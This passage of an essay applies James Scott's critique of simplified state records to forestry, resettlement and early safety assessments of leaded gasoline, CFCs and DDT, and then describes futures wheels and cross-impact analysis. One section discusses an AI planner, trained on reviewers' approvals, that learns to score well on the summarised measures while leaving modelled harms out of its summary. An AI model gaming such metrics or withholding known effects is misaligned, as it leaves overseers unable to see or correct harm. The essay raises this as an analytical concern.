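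On Scott's account, the second crop often grew worse than the first, which had lived partly on soil that the old forest had built up. With the underbrush and rotting wood gone, there were fewer birds and insects, and fewer nutrients returned to the soil. Storms could flatten whole stands of same-aged trees, and pests that attacked spruce had nothing but spruce around them. Scott relied on the German forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters tried to replace what they had removed by putting up nest boxes for birds and bringing in ant colonies, which schoolchildren looked after.

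Even if Plochmann's figure is right, it doesn't show that the planted forests produced less wood than the forests they replaced. If the first planting produced about 43 percent more wood than the old forest, a later planting could produce 30 percent less than the first and still match the old forest. If the loss was 20 percent, the first planting would need to have produced only 25 percent more.

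Later research gives the claim about yields limited support. Foresters in Saxony reported in the 1920s that second and third plantings were growing poorly, but Julian Evans, in a 1999 review of the evidence on plantations, blamed this mainly on planting spruce on unsuitable sites. Research stations founded in the 1870s followed experimental plots for decades and found that, on many sites, pure spruce produced far more wood than mixed stands. In stands measured after 1960, growth rates and the amount of standing timber were 50 to 100 percent above the range in the old tables. This doesn't prove that the soil was undamaged, since a warmer climate and extra nitrogen from polluted air may have sped up growth enough to hide any damage.

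Scott also used the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, for the worst results of scientific forestry, but Germans mostly associate it with the 1980s fear that air pollution was killing the forests. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich found that acid rain slowed growth on their experimental plots only temporarily, although few of the plots were on the mountain ridges where the damage was greatest.

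Scott's claim that uniform forests are fragile has held up better than his claim about yields. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports that Germany's standing spruce fell by 17 percent between 2012 and 2022, to just over a billion cubic metres. That is a loss of roughly 200 million cubic metres. The article forecasts that supply will be half its present level from 2050, and it attributes the changes to climate change. Drought weakened the trees, and bark beetles spread easily through stands where every tree was a suitable host. But pine, which Germans also grow in uniform stands, increased by 24 million cubic metres over the same decade, so uniformity can't be the whole explanation.

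Some foresters had objected early on, but the tables did not record what they wanted to keep. August Niemann argued in 1815 against replacing broadleaved woods with conifers because it would change the whole character of a region, and Edmund von Berg defended broadleaved woods in the 1830s and 1840s.

### Tanzania and Brasília

Between 1973 and 1976, President Julius Nyerere's government moved about five million rural Tanzanians into new villages, often by force. Nyerere said that people scattered across the countryside could not share tractors or have schools, hospitals and clean water. Villages also made it easier for the state to collect taxes and tell farmers what to grow.

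Officials in Tanzania often chose village sites beside roads, where the soil might be poor or unsuitable for the crops people knew. According to Scott, whom DeLong quotes, farmers lived too far from their fields to protect their crops from pests, crowding helped to spread cholera and livestock diseases, and herds that had to return to one village ruined the grazing around it. Tanzania had to import large amounts of food in these years, but there was also a drought in 1973 and 1974, so it is hard to say how much of the shortage resulted from the resettlement. Nyerere got part of what he wanted, since more than 90 percent of children were enrolled in primary school by about 1980. Scott thought the damage would have been worse if the state had been stronger and if farmers hadn't run away, smuggled and traded unofficially.

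Brasília, which became Brazil's capital in 1960, shows how a planned settlement can depend on an unplanned one. Its designers put homes, offices and traffic in separate zones. They provided housing for officials but no permanent homes for the more than 60,000 labourers who came to build the city, whom they expected to leave. Many stayed, occupied land outside the plan and demanded the right to live there, and the government recognized their settlements as towns. By 1980, according to figures Scott took from the anthropologist James Holston, three-quarters of the population lived in settlements the designers had not anticipated. The planned centre had less than half the residents the designers had expected. A description of that centre alone would present it as a working city but leave out the cleaners, builders and shopkeepers from outside the plan on whom it depended.

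### Metis and dispersed knowledge

Scott used the Greek word *metis* for practical knowledge that people gain by doing something repeatedly in a particular place. In one of his examples, red ants were ruining a mango tree in a Malaysian village. An old man knew that small black ants were enemies of the red ones and laid their eggs in the curled dead fronds of a certain palm. He left fronds where the black ants would use them, waited until the eggs began to hatch, and leaned the fronds against the tree. The black ants drove the red ones away. His method depended on years of watching the local ants, and no ministry would have thought to ask him about them.

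The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He wrote that the knowledge an economy needs exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate individuals, so no central planner can collect it all. Hayek's solution was the price system. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people who use tin economize on it without needing to know that the mine closed.

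A price leaves out even more than a plan summary does. It can still work because each buyer combines it with local knowledge and decides only for themselves. When the price of tin rises, one buyer switches to aluminium, and another keeps buying tin because nothing else will do. A reviewer with only a summary has to make one decision for everyone without that local knowledge.

Prices omit some of the same things as the forestry tables. Sawmills pay for timber, so a landowner interested only in profit would have planted spruce without a ministry's order. Scott thought that large-scale capitalism simplified the world much as states did, and he declined to endorse Hayek's politics. Cato Unbound's *Of Hayek and Rubber Tomatoes* (2010) makes the disagreement look smaller. It argues that Hayek never claimed markets were better than other bottom-up processes, and cites the internet's technical standards,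 which emerged from competition even though nobody bought or sold them.

### Bad descriptions and unchecked power

Scott didn't think that a simplified record was enough to cause a disaster. He gave four conditions that were present in the worst cases:

- The state simplifies nature and society so that it can administer them.
- Planners hold what he called a high-modernist ideology, a strong confidence that experts can redesign society along scientific lines.
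- An authoritarian state is willing and able to use force to carry out the design.
- The public is too weak to resist.

The simplified record is a problem of description. High-modernist ideology is partly a problem of description too, because it leads planners to trust the record too much. Force and a weak public are problems of power. Understanding Society's *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) argues that Scott's view is anti-authoritarian and not opposed to science, which fits this division between description and power.

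Power mattered more in some cases than in others. German foresters needed little force to plant spruce, and private owners had their own reasons to plant it, though villagers lost the use of some woodland. Brazil had an elected government when it built Brasília, and the labourers could protest until they got somewhere to live. In Tanzania, the state could move people who didn't want to go.

Soviet collectivization, another of Scott's cases, is hard to explain as a failure of description. Scott thought new archival evidence supported the higher estimates of the death toll, about 10 million, but he also pointed out that the collective farms largely gave Stalin the grain and political control over the countryside that he wanted. The peasants had no way to refuse, and a more detailed record of their farming might have helped officials find more grain.

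### Simplifications that worked

Scott chose cases that ended badly, so his book can't show how often simplifying schemes fail. He admitted that modern states need simplification, and that the same records can support welfare programmes or persecution. This answers the charge that he opposed all planning, but it leaves him with a narrower theory. That theory is hard to test because nobody has a list of every large scheme that met his four conditions, including the successful ones.

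Standard measures are one of the successes. Before the Revolution, France had a huge number of local units, and a landlord might collect rent in a large bushel and sell the grain in a smaller one. Scott discussed such abuses himself. Local people understood their measures well, but landlords still cheated them.

Smallpox vaccination also worked with almost no information about the people who received it, because one vaccine protects almost everybody. The World Health Organization's campaign initially aimed to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population in affected countries. This target was easy to count, but the disease kept spreading in some places that had reached it. After 1967, health workers increasingly searched for outbreaks, with help from local people who knew who was ill, and vaccinated those nearby. The last natural case was in 1977.

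Practical knowledge can also be wrong for centuries. Doctors bled patients for some two thousand years, and many were sure from experience that it helped. In the 1830s the French physician Pierre Louis compared death rates among 77 pneumonia patients. Of those bled in the first four days of illness, 44 percent died, compared with 25 percent of those bled later. His groups were small and he hadn't assigned patients at random, but his count was better evidence than any doctor's memory of his own successes.

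DeLong accepts most of Scott's case against central planning. He mainly objects that Hayek and other Austrian economists had made it decades earlier and that Scott barely acknowledged them. Crooked Timber's *DeLong, Scott and Hayek* (2007) replies that Scott was mainly trying to persuade people on the left to distrust grand planners, and that a long discussion of Hayek would have made the book less persuasive to them. That may explain why Scott said so little about Hayek, but whether he gave enough credit has no bearing on whether the mechanism he describes is real.

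DeLong also asks why Scott began with German forests when English farmers of about a century earlier had used systematic experiments to find crop rotations that gave high yields without exhausting the soil. The farmers were measuring and simplifying too, but one difference is that a farmer who chooses a bad rotation finds out within a few harvests, whereas a forester may have to wait a century. Doctors could have learned as quickly as farmers, but few of them counted their results. So a simplified description is most dangerous when its errors take a long time to appear or when nobody checks for them.

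### A detailed model and a short summary

An AI planner might overcome much of what limited the Prussian foresters. It could use satellite images and soil sensors to keep a separate record for every tree. In "AI's Use of Knowledge in Society" (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI may be able to write down knowledge that used to exist only in workers' heads, and to process far more of it than any human planner. For example, an AI that had observed enough mango trees might have suggested the palm fronds. These abilities would weaken Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot.

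Some local knowledge would still be missing. A farmer who hides part of the harvest from the tax collector will also try to hide it from a sensor, and nobody can record in advance the fixes people will invent when something breaks.

Henry Farrell and Marion Fourcade apply Scott's ideas to machine learning in "The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism" (2023). Bureaucrats sort people into crude categories, but people can usually find out which category they are in and organize to change the rules. An algorithm may sort people more finely, by patterns they can't see, which makes it harder for them to object together. On this view, a more accurate description could worsen the problem of power that Scott describes.

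Whatever the planner knows, the human reviewer still gets a simplified account. Suppose an AI's model of a forest contains 50 measurements for each of a million trees, and the summary has room for 20 figures. The reviewer sees one figure for every 2.5 million in the model. A good summary could still be enough if the planner picked the right 20. (Whether it would report the effects it had modelled is a separate question.)

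Scott's third step, reshaping the world to fit the record, could then happen through the summary. If reviewers approve forest plans for their timber and cost, and developers train the planner on those approvals, it will learn to propose plans that do well on those two measures. It could model the forest's beetles in detail and still recommend spruce. Adding a figure for beetles to the summary would help the beetles, but the planner might then do worse on something else the summary leaves out.

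Scott recommended small, reversible steps. A forestry agency could plant spruce on a tenth of its land and keep mixed woodland beside it for comparison. This guards against mistakes that show up quickly, such as trees that die young, but not against soil that declines over a century.

Letting people refuse gives a reviewer information that the planner may not have. If Tanzanian families had been free to stay where they were, officials would have learned which sites had bad soil by seeing how many people refused to move there. Similarly, if an AI agent planned to move market traders to a new hall, the city could keep the old market open for a year and count who went back. But nobody can individually refuse dirtier air or a busier road, so for those effects the reviewer still depends on the summary.

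## What early assessments of leaded gasoline, CFCs and DDT missed

Individuals could not avoid breathing lead from exhaust fumes, so Americans in the 1920s depended on what a few experts told the government about it. Experts later made similar early judgements about CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, and about the insecticide DDT, and in all three cases they missed most of the harm.

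Sometimes people knew about a harm but left it out of the decision. Sometimes they could have discovered it with the methods of the time, but nobody studied it. Sometimes nobody could have foreseen it with the science of the day. Which case applies can depend on the date, because a harm that was unforeseeable in 1930 may have been discoverable by 1960.

### Leaded gasoline

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to gasoline prevents knocking, the uncontrolled burning that limits how tightly an engine can compress its fuel. This let engines get more work out of each gallon. William Mansfield Clark, a government chemist, warned in October 1922 that the additive could be a serious menace to public health, but leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923.

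In 1924, workers who handled the concentrated lead additive for gasoline at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to go mad. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports five deaths, and convulsions in 80 percent of those affected. The federal Bureau of Mines had meanwhile tested exhaust fumes on animals and reported no effect, but critics told The World, a New York newspaper, that the manufacturers had been able to influence the tests. In a February 1925 letter from Yale University, the physiologist Yandell Henderson urged the Surgeon General to appoint a commission to investigate.

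The Surgeon General called a one-day conference that May, two weeks after the manufacturers had suspended sales. The U.S. Public Health Service's transcript, *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), shows that several speakers considered harms beyond the factory deaths. Joseph Aub of Harvard, who studied lead poisoning, calculated that if all American gasoline contained the additive, cars would scatter about 50,000 tons of lead a year as fine powder. He didn't know whether this would poison anyone, but he wanted proof that it wouldn't before sales resumed. Henderson pointed out that many people already carried lead in their bodies, so a little more could make them ill. The same reasoning applies to a stream that earlier mines have already brought close to its limit.

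Alice Hamilton, Harvard's professor of industrial medicine, told the conference that lead was "a slow and cumulative poison" that seldom produces striking symptoms. She said a factory could take precautions, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?" She urged chemists to find a substitute. Charles Kettering, president of the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive, had already told the conference that alcohols and some other fuels allowed high compression without knocking. But the conference asked only for a study of leaded gasoline's hazards, so the investigators had no reason to compare it with alternatives.

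Ethyl's representatives wanted the decision to rest on facts instead of fears. One of them, Frank Howard, called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Robert Kehoe, a doctor who did research for the company, promised that Ethyl would stop distribution at once if anyone showed an actual danger. That left the burden of proof with the people who were worried. Kehoe's experiment on guinea pigs had failed because the untreated animals contained about as much lead as the treated ones. Staff had kept them all in a room where the company was storing returned cans of the additive. Kehoe considered this a mistake with no bearing on ordinary gasoline, but Henderson thought it a fair illustration of what happens when people leave lead lying about.

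### The 1926 committee

The conference gave a committee of seven medical and scientific authorities about seven months to report. Their findings appear in the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). Government doctors examined 252 men, mostly in Dayton and Cincinnati, measured the lead in their faeces, and counted their stippled red blood cells, which can be a sign that the body has absorbed lead.

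| Group | Men | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary gasoline | 36 | 12% had definite stippling |
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 | 12% had definite stippling |
| Garage and fuel workers, ordinary gasoline | 21 | More stippling than the drivers |
| Garage and fuel workers, leaded gasoline | 57 | More again, and 15% excreted a high level of lead |
| Workers in lead industries | 61 | Over 90% had stippling, and over 80% excreted a high level of lead |

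The study was good for its time. The government paid for it, it included control groups, and most of the examiners didn't know which men had used leaded fuel. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, as long as regulations controlled its sale and use. But it also warned that widespread use might create very different conditions, and that even the slight storage of lead it had seen might eventually cause chronic disease. It asked Congress for money to continue the research. A second conference, which Hamilton attended, adopted the report unanimously.

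The committee acknowledged that it had studied few people for a short time. A typical subject had used leaded gasoline for about two years. The study included no women or children, although the question concerned general use. Its data also show a less obvious weakness in that leaded fuel had never exceeded 5 percent of the gasoline sold in either city. Both groups of drivers worked in Dayton and breathed the same air, so comparing them could show the effect of driving a car that used leaded gasoline, but not of living in a city where nearly every car did. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, puts leaded gasoline's later share of US gasoline at about 90 percent, at least 18 times as high as in either city.

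Sales resumed in 1926. LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* reports that nobody acted on the recommendation for further independent study. Kovarik adds that the industry financed scientists willing to support it, and for the next four decades much of the American research on the subject came from Kehoe's laboratory.

### What lead did to children

In a national survey in 1976–1980, 99.8 percent of young American children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. US authorities now recommend intervening at 3.5 micrograms per decilitre. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* puts the 1970s threshold for concern at 60, roughly the level at which a child becomes visibly ill. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children who were not visibly ill did worse on intelligence tests if their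 baby teeth contained more lead.

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that lead had lowered Americans' IQs by a total of 824,097,690 points as of 2015. HealthDay's *Many U.S. Adults Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (2022) reports the study's average as 2.6 points per person, which is too small a loss for a parent to notice in one child.

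The nine-digit total looks much more precise than the method allows. No national survey measured blood lead before 1976, so the researchers had to infer children's levels before then from gasoline use. They took the loss of IQ at each level from other studies. The total also includes harm from paint and pipes. But even if lead were only half as damaging as they assumed, the loss would still exceed 400 million IQ points.

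The committee knew that lead accumulates and said so in its report, but left it out of the conclusion that people remembered. The harm to children is harder to classify. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* finds no convincing evidence before 1979 that low levels of lead reduced IQ, but a study like Needleman's was probably feasible decades before he did it. Intelligence tests were common by the 1920s, and Aub told the 1925 conference that his team had measured lead in bones from 26 amputations. In 1943 two Boston doctors, Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord, reported that children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning often failed at school. Such a study would still have been difficult at that time because small amounts of lead were hard to measure, and the committee could not have discovered the harm in the seven months it had to report.

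### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also helped to invent the first CFC refrigerant. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and leaks could kill people. In 1928, he and Albert Henne made a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine and tested it on a guinea pig, which survived. The next batch killed the animal because it was made from a contaminated bottle of raw material. Midgley later wrote that four of his five bottles were contaminated, and that the team might have given up if he had opened one of those first.

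In 1930 Thomas Midgley inhaled a purified CFC in front of chemists and blew out a candle with it, to show that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable. The Bureau of Mines exposed dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs to high concentrations for weeks without killing any, and a testing laboratory backed by fire insurers placed the gas in its least toxic class. These results were correct. CFCs were much safer than earlier refrigerants for anyone standing near a leaking refrigerator, but nobody asked where the gas went after it leaked.

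In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock sailed from Britain to Antarctica with a detector he had invented that could find a few parts of a chemical in a trillion parts of air. He found one CFC in the air throughout the voyage, in amounts suggesting that most of the gas ever made was still in the atmosphere. In their 1973 paper, Lovelock and his colleagues treated the gas as a useful way to track winds and said it posed "no conceivable hazard".

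A year later, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would eventually destroy it:

1. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, and rain doesn't wash them out, so over several years winds carry them up to the stratosphere.
2. There, ultraviolet light that can't reach the ground splits the molecule and frees a chlorine atom (Cl).
3. The atom takes oxygen from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
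4. The chlorine monoxide then meets a single oxygen atom: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
5. The chlorine is free again and returns to step 3. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it.

Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Some CFCs last about a century, so damage to the ozone layer would continue long after production stopped.

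DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, advertised in 1975 that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, much as Kehoe had promised about leaded gasoline fifty years earlier. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, but CFCs were still used in refrigeration. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual ozone loss at about 16 percent in 1979 but only 2 to 4 percent in 1984.

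In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s, which no model had predicted. Researchers soon worked out that icy clouds in the polar winter turn relatively harmless chlorine compounds into chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into atoms in spring. Molina and Rowland had been right about the danger but had missed its most dramatic effect. The British team found the ozone hole because it had been measuring ozone in the same place since 1957.

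In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC production, and they later agreed to end it. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, reports that at its worst in 2025 the Antarctic ozone hole lacked 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. Weather affects the size of the hole, so one mild year is weak evidence of recovery. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066. The treaty's members must review the science at least every four years, most recently with the help of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The 1926 committee on leaded gasoline also wanted research to continue, but no law required it.

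In 1930, nobody could have foreseen that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. Fritz Weigert had shown in the laboratory in 1907 that chlorine and light destroy ozone, but nobody knew that CFCs would survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, or that companies would make hundreds of thousands of tons a year. By the 1960s, production was soaring, and researchers could have used Lovelock's detector to discover that CFCs persist in the air. Anyone who discovered this would have had good reason to ask, as Molina and Rowland later did, what eventually happens to CFCs in the atmosphere.

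### DDT

Paul Müller, a chemist at the Swiss firm Geigy, discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects. The US Army wanted to know whether DDT would control typhus and malaria without poisoning soldiers. Government laboratories tested it on insects, animals and a few volunteers, and found that people could safely wear the powder. In the winter of 1943–44, Allied teams dusted more than a million people in Naples with louse powder, much of it DDT, and helped stop a typhus epidemic.

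Those tests supported a brief military use against deadly diseases. In August 1945 the government released DDT for civilian sale, and farmers and foresters were soon spraying it over millions of acres. The federal insecticide law of the time dealt with adulteration and misleading labels, so nobody had to assess the new use.

By then there was evidence against treating the two uses alike. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration reported in 1945 that dogs stored DDT in their fat and passed it on in their milk. The Fish and Wildlife Service tested DDT outdoors, and in 1946 its biologists Clarence Cottam and Elmer Higgins warned that even light spraying could kill fish and that heavier spraying killed birds. They advised using as little as possible.

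DDT barely dissolves in water but dissolves easily in fat, and animals get rid of it slowly. In 1967 George Woodwell, Charles Wurster and Peter Isaacson published measurements of DDT and its breakdown products in a salt marsh on Long Island, where officials had sprayed against mosquitoes for about twenty years.

| Source | Parts per million | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.00005 | – |
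| Plankton | 0.04 | 800 |
| Silversides, a small fish | 0.23 | 6 |
| Needlefish, which eat small fish | 2.07 | 9 |
| Cormorant, which eats fish | 26.4 | 13 |

The cormorant contained more than 500,000 times the concentration in the water. The figure for water is the least certain because the amount was so tiny, and plankton absorb DDT directly instead of eating it. Higher up, the increase follows from how much a predator eats. If a bird eats a fraction *m* of its own weight each day, absorbs a share *k* of the DDT in its food and loses a fraction *λ* of its stored DDT daily, its concentration will level off at

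*k* × *m* / *λ*

times that of its prey. A bird that eats a fifth of its weight, absorbs 80 percent and loses 1 percent would reach 16 times the concentration in the fish.

Birds of prey were declining by the 1950s. Derek Ratcliffe, a British biologist, had noticed peregrine falcons breaking their own eggs, so he weighed and measured eggshells in museums and private collections. In 1967 he reported that the shells had become nearly a fifth lighter from about 1947, soon after DDT came into general use. Later experiments showed that DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, thins the shells of some bird species.

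When DDT went on general sale, officials already had evidence that it was stored in fat and killed fish, but this evidence played little part in the decision. Anyone could have discovered the build-up along the food chain by sampling a sprayed marsh a few years later. Eggshell thinning was less clearly discoverable. Nobody in 1945 could have predicted DDE's effect on eggshells, and a test on chickens or quail would probably have missed it because those birds are much less sensitive than falcons. But from about 1950, a biologist could have found it by weighing eggshells in a museum collection.

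### The 1972 decision and malaria

After seven months of hearings, an examiner at the Environmental Protection Agency recommended in April 1972 that the United States keep allowing DDT's essential uses. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, overruled him that June and cancelled almost all of them, citing the danger to wildlife and possibly to people. He still allowed exports and use against disease.

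DDT greatly reduced malaria, though some supporters exaggerated how much. Sri Lanka recorded about 2.8 million cases in 1946 and 17 in 1963, after years of spraying houses. It then stopped routine spraying and had more than 500,000 cases in 1969. In a 1970 report, the National Academy of Sciences credited DDT with preventing 500 million malaria deaths in little more than two decades. That figure is too high, because it implies that malaria would otherwise have killed over 20 million people a year, several times any plausible number.

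Mosquitoes in many places became resistant to DDT, partly because farmers sprayed so much of it. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants in force since 2004, bans DDT in farming but lets countries use it against disease when they have no suitable alternative. India and a few African countries have been the main users. Spraying the inside walls of a house takes far less DDT than spraying fields, and little of it reaches marshes. A reviewer who could only accept or reject DDT for all uses would have lost either the falcons or the malaria control.

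### How the assessments compare

| | Leaded gasoline | CFCs | DDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does its sale and use make people ill? | Would a leak poison or burn anyone nearby? | Will it control typhus and malaria without poisoning soldiers? |
| What experts measured | Signs of lead in 252 men, mostly after about two years | Flammability, and toxicity to animals over weeks | Effect on insects, and short-term toxicity |
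| Who supplied the data | Manufacturers at first, then government doctors | The inventor, a federal bureau and an insurers' laboratory | Army and civilian government laboratories |
| Conclusion | No good grounds to prohibit it | A safe refrigerant | Safe enough for wartime use |
| Known and left out | Lead builds up in the body | Nothing, in 1930 | Storage in fat, deaths of fish and birds |
| Discoverable but not studied | Exposure of children and harm to their learning | By the 1960s, the persistence of the gas | Build-up along food chains, and thin eggshells once they appeared |
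| Not foreseeable at the time | The size of the IQ loss at low levels | In 1930, any loss of ozone | How DDE thins eggshells |

Biased data explain less of this than one might expect. Public money paid for the 1926 study, and the tests of CFCs gave the right answers. The assessments failed mainly because the eventual use was much larger than the one that experts had examined, and nobody had to assess the substance again when its use grew. More of the important harms were discoverable than unforeseeable. That matters for plan summaries because a better summary could not have included them, whereas further research could have. (Structured methods for deciding what to look for might have helped as well.)

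### Would anyone have known at the time?

Sorting harms like this is risky, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was predictable. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who didn't know the outcome gave the British about a 34 percent chance of winning, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57 percent. In a second experiment, knowing the outcome still swayed people even when he told them to answer as if they didn't know it. He called the effect creeping determinism, and others now call it hindsight bias.

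The best protection against hindsight is to use only documents from before the outcome, such as the transcript that contains Aub's figure of 50,000 tons and Hamilton's warning. That transcript also shows why a sensible official might have doubted the critics. Henderson's warning was right in general but wrong about the amount of lead and the kind of harm. He calculated that people in busy streets would inhale half a milligram of lead in ten hours, which implies about 110 micrograms per cubic metre of air. In the 1960s, when nearly all gasoline was leaded, surveyors in American cities usually found much less than that, even in heavy traffic. He also expected recognizable lead poisoning, rather than slightly lower test scores in children who seemed healthy.

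An official who followed the ozone research would have had similar trouble. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston warned that exhaust from a planned fleet of supersonic airliners could halve the ozone layer. By the end of the decade, revised models predicted a far smaller effect, and some predicted an increase in ozone. Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs came from the same young science, and official estimates of the danger were falling just before Farman's team reported the ozone hole.

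### False alarms

The fullest collection of cases like these is *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. The volumes cover all three substances, along with asbestos, mercury and others. The contributors generally conclude that governments had early warnings and acted too late. But the agency chose most of the cases because the harm turned out to be real, so the collection can't show how often early warnings are right.

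The agency tried to answer this objection in the second volume. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had regulated a harmless product or activity. They judged only four to be false alarms. One was the US swine flu campaign of 1976. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine gave some of them a paralysing nerve disease. The others were saccharin, food irradiation and a fungal disease of maize. In most of the remaining cases, they found that the risk was real or still scientifically unsettled.

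This is good evidence that critics of regulation often call something a false alarm too soon. It doesn't mean that 95 percent of warnings are correct, because the list contains only cases that somebody had complained about and omits most warnings that officials looked into and quietly dropped. An unsettled risk may also turn out to be harmless.

Even a good warning system will raise many false alarms if serious hidden harms are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 new substances cause such a harm, and experts raise concerns about 8 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990. Only 8 of their 107 warnings, or 7.5 percent, will be right. If each harmful substance would do $10 billion of damage and a ban costs $2 billion, a ban is worthwhile only when the chance of harm exceeds 20 percent, so banning all 107 would be a mistake.

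Ignoring them would also be a mistake. Suppose a $5 million study correctly classifies nine in ten harmful substances and nine in ten harmless ones. About 17 of the 107 would fail, and 42 percent of those would be harmful, which is enough to justify banning all 17. The studies would cost about $535 million and the bans about $34 billion, and together they would prevent about $72 billion of damage.

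The 1926 committee had asked for further study of this kind. When Ethyl wanted permission in 1959 to put more lead in each gallon, a new Public Health Service committee said it regretted that the service had never done the research, but approved the increase.

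## Methods for finding second- and third-order consequences

Even a well-funded committee has to decide what to look for. The doctors who examined drivers for the 1926 report looked for signs of lead in adults, so they would not have noticed the harm to children's learning, however careful they were. Futurists and project managers have devised several methods for listing more effects before anyone starts measuring.

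### Futures wheels

The simplest method is the futures wheel, which Jerome Glenn invented in 1971. *The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021) describes how a group writes a plan in the middle of a sheet of paper and draws a ring of likely consequences around it. The leader then tells the group to forget the plan and list the likely consequences of each item in the ring. These form a second ring, and the group can keep adding rings as long as this seems useful. The group usually leaves criticism and editing until the end.

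For the delivery plan, in which vans stop in the traffic lane, part of the wheel might look like this.

| First ring | Second ring |
|---|---|
| Deliveries get cheaper | People order more; local shops lose customers |
| Drivers wait behind vans | Some cut through side streets; some set off earlier |
| Buses run late | Some passengers switch to cars; the bus company needs more buses |
| Cyclists swerve around vans | More collisions; fewer children cycle to school |
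| Parking attendants lose their jobs | Fewer people notice other illegal parking; some families move away |
| Rival firms lose business | They copy the plan; they ask the city to ban it |

Passengers who switch to cars add to the traffic behind the vans, so this branch leads back to the first ring. Glenn thinks the wheel is good at revealing such loops. In his example, new highways attract drivers, and the resulting congestion leads to more highways.

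The wheel soon becomes too big to use. If every item has six consequences, there are 6 in the first ring, 36 in the second and 216 in the third, or 258 in all. At two minutes each, the group would need more than eight hours. Glenn warns that an undisciplined group can end up with "intellectual spaghetti".

The original futures wheel has no place for probabilities, an omission that Pacinelli's *The Futures Polygon* set out to correct. But crossing out unlikely items one by one can remove a lot of real effects. Suppose each item leads to six possible consequences, each with a 30 percent chance of following from the one before it. Any particular third-order consequence then has a 2.7 percent chance of happening, and a sensible group would probably drop it. But there are 216 third-order consequences, so about six of them should happen.

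Peter Wagschal, whom Glenn quotes, recommended entering a consequence only if everyone in the group finds it plausible. This keeps out wild speculation, but also consequences that only one member understands. Under this rule, a single Ethyl representative could have kept Alice Hamilton's warning about leaded gasoline off the futures wheel.

### Cross-impact analysis

The branches of a wheel can also make one another more or less likely. In 1966, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis to account for these interactions, starting with a promotional game for an aluminium company. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event on a card happened, then turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events.

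Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, programmed the method in 1968. When one event happened, their program changed the probability *P* of another by the rule

new probability = *P* + *s* × *P* × (1 − *P*)

where *s* runs from −1 for a strong discouraging effect to 1 for a strong encouraging one. (The full rule also weakened the effect if the first event came late.) With *s* at 1, a 50 percent chance rises to 75 percent, but a 2 percent chance rises only to about 4 percent. Selwyn Enzer, who later revised the method, objected to this limit. It is a serious defect for anyone looking for hidden harm, because under this rule no single event can turn a remote danger into a likely one.

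*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) uses odds instead, which removes the limit. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. The example below uses invented figures to apply this version to three possible consequences of the delivery plan.

| | Rivals copy the plan | Bus use falls by a tenth | City bans stopping in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance if neither of the others happens | 50% | 20% | 20% |
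| Chance if rivals copy the plan | – | 50% | 50% |
| Chance if bus use falls | 50% | – | 50% |
| Chance if the city bans stopping | 20% | 10% | – |

If rivals copy the plan, the chance of a ban rises from 20 to 50 percent, which multiplies the odds by 4, from 0.25 to 1. A fall in bus use also multiplies the odds by 4. If both happen, the odds of a ban are 0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4, which is a chance of 80 percent.

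A computer then picks one of the three events at random, draws a random number to decide whether it happens, adjusts the probabilities of the others if it does, and moves on to the next event. After many repetitions, the share of runs in which an event happened is its new probability. Here the chance of copying drops slightly to 47 percent, while the chances of a fall in bus use and of a ban rise to 26 and 31 percent.

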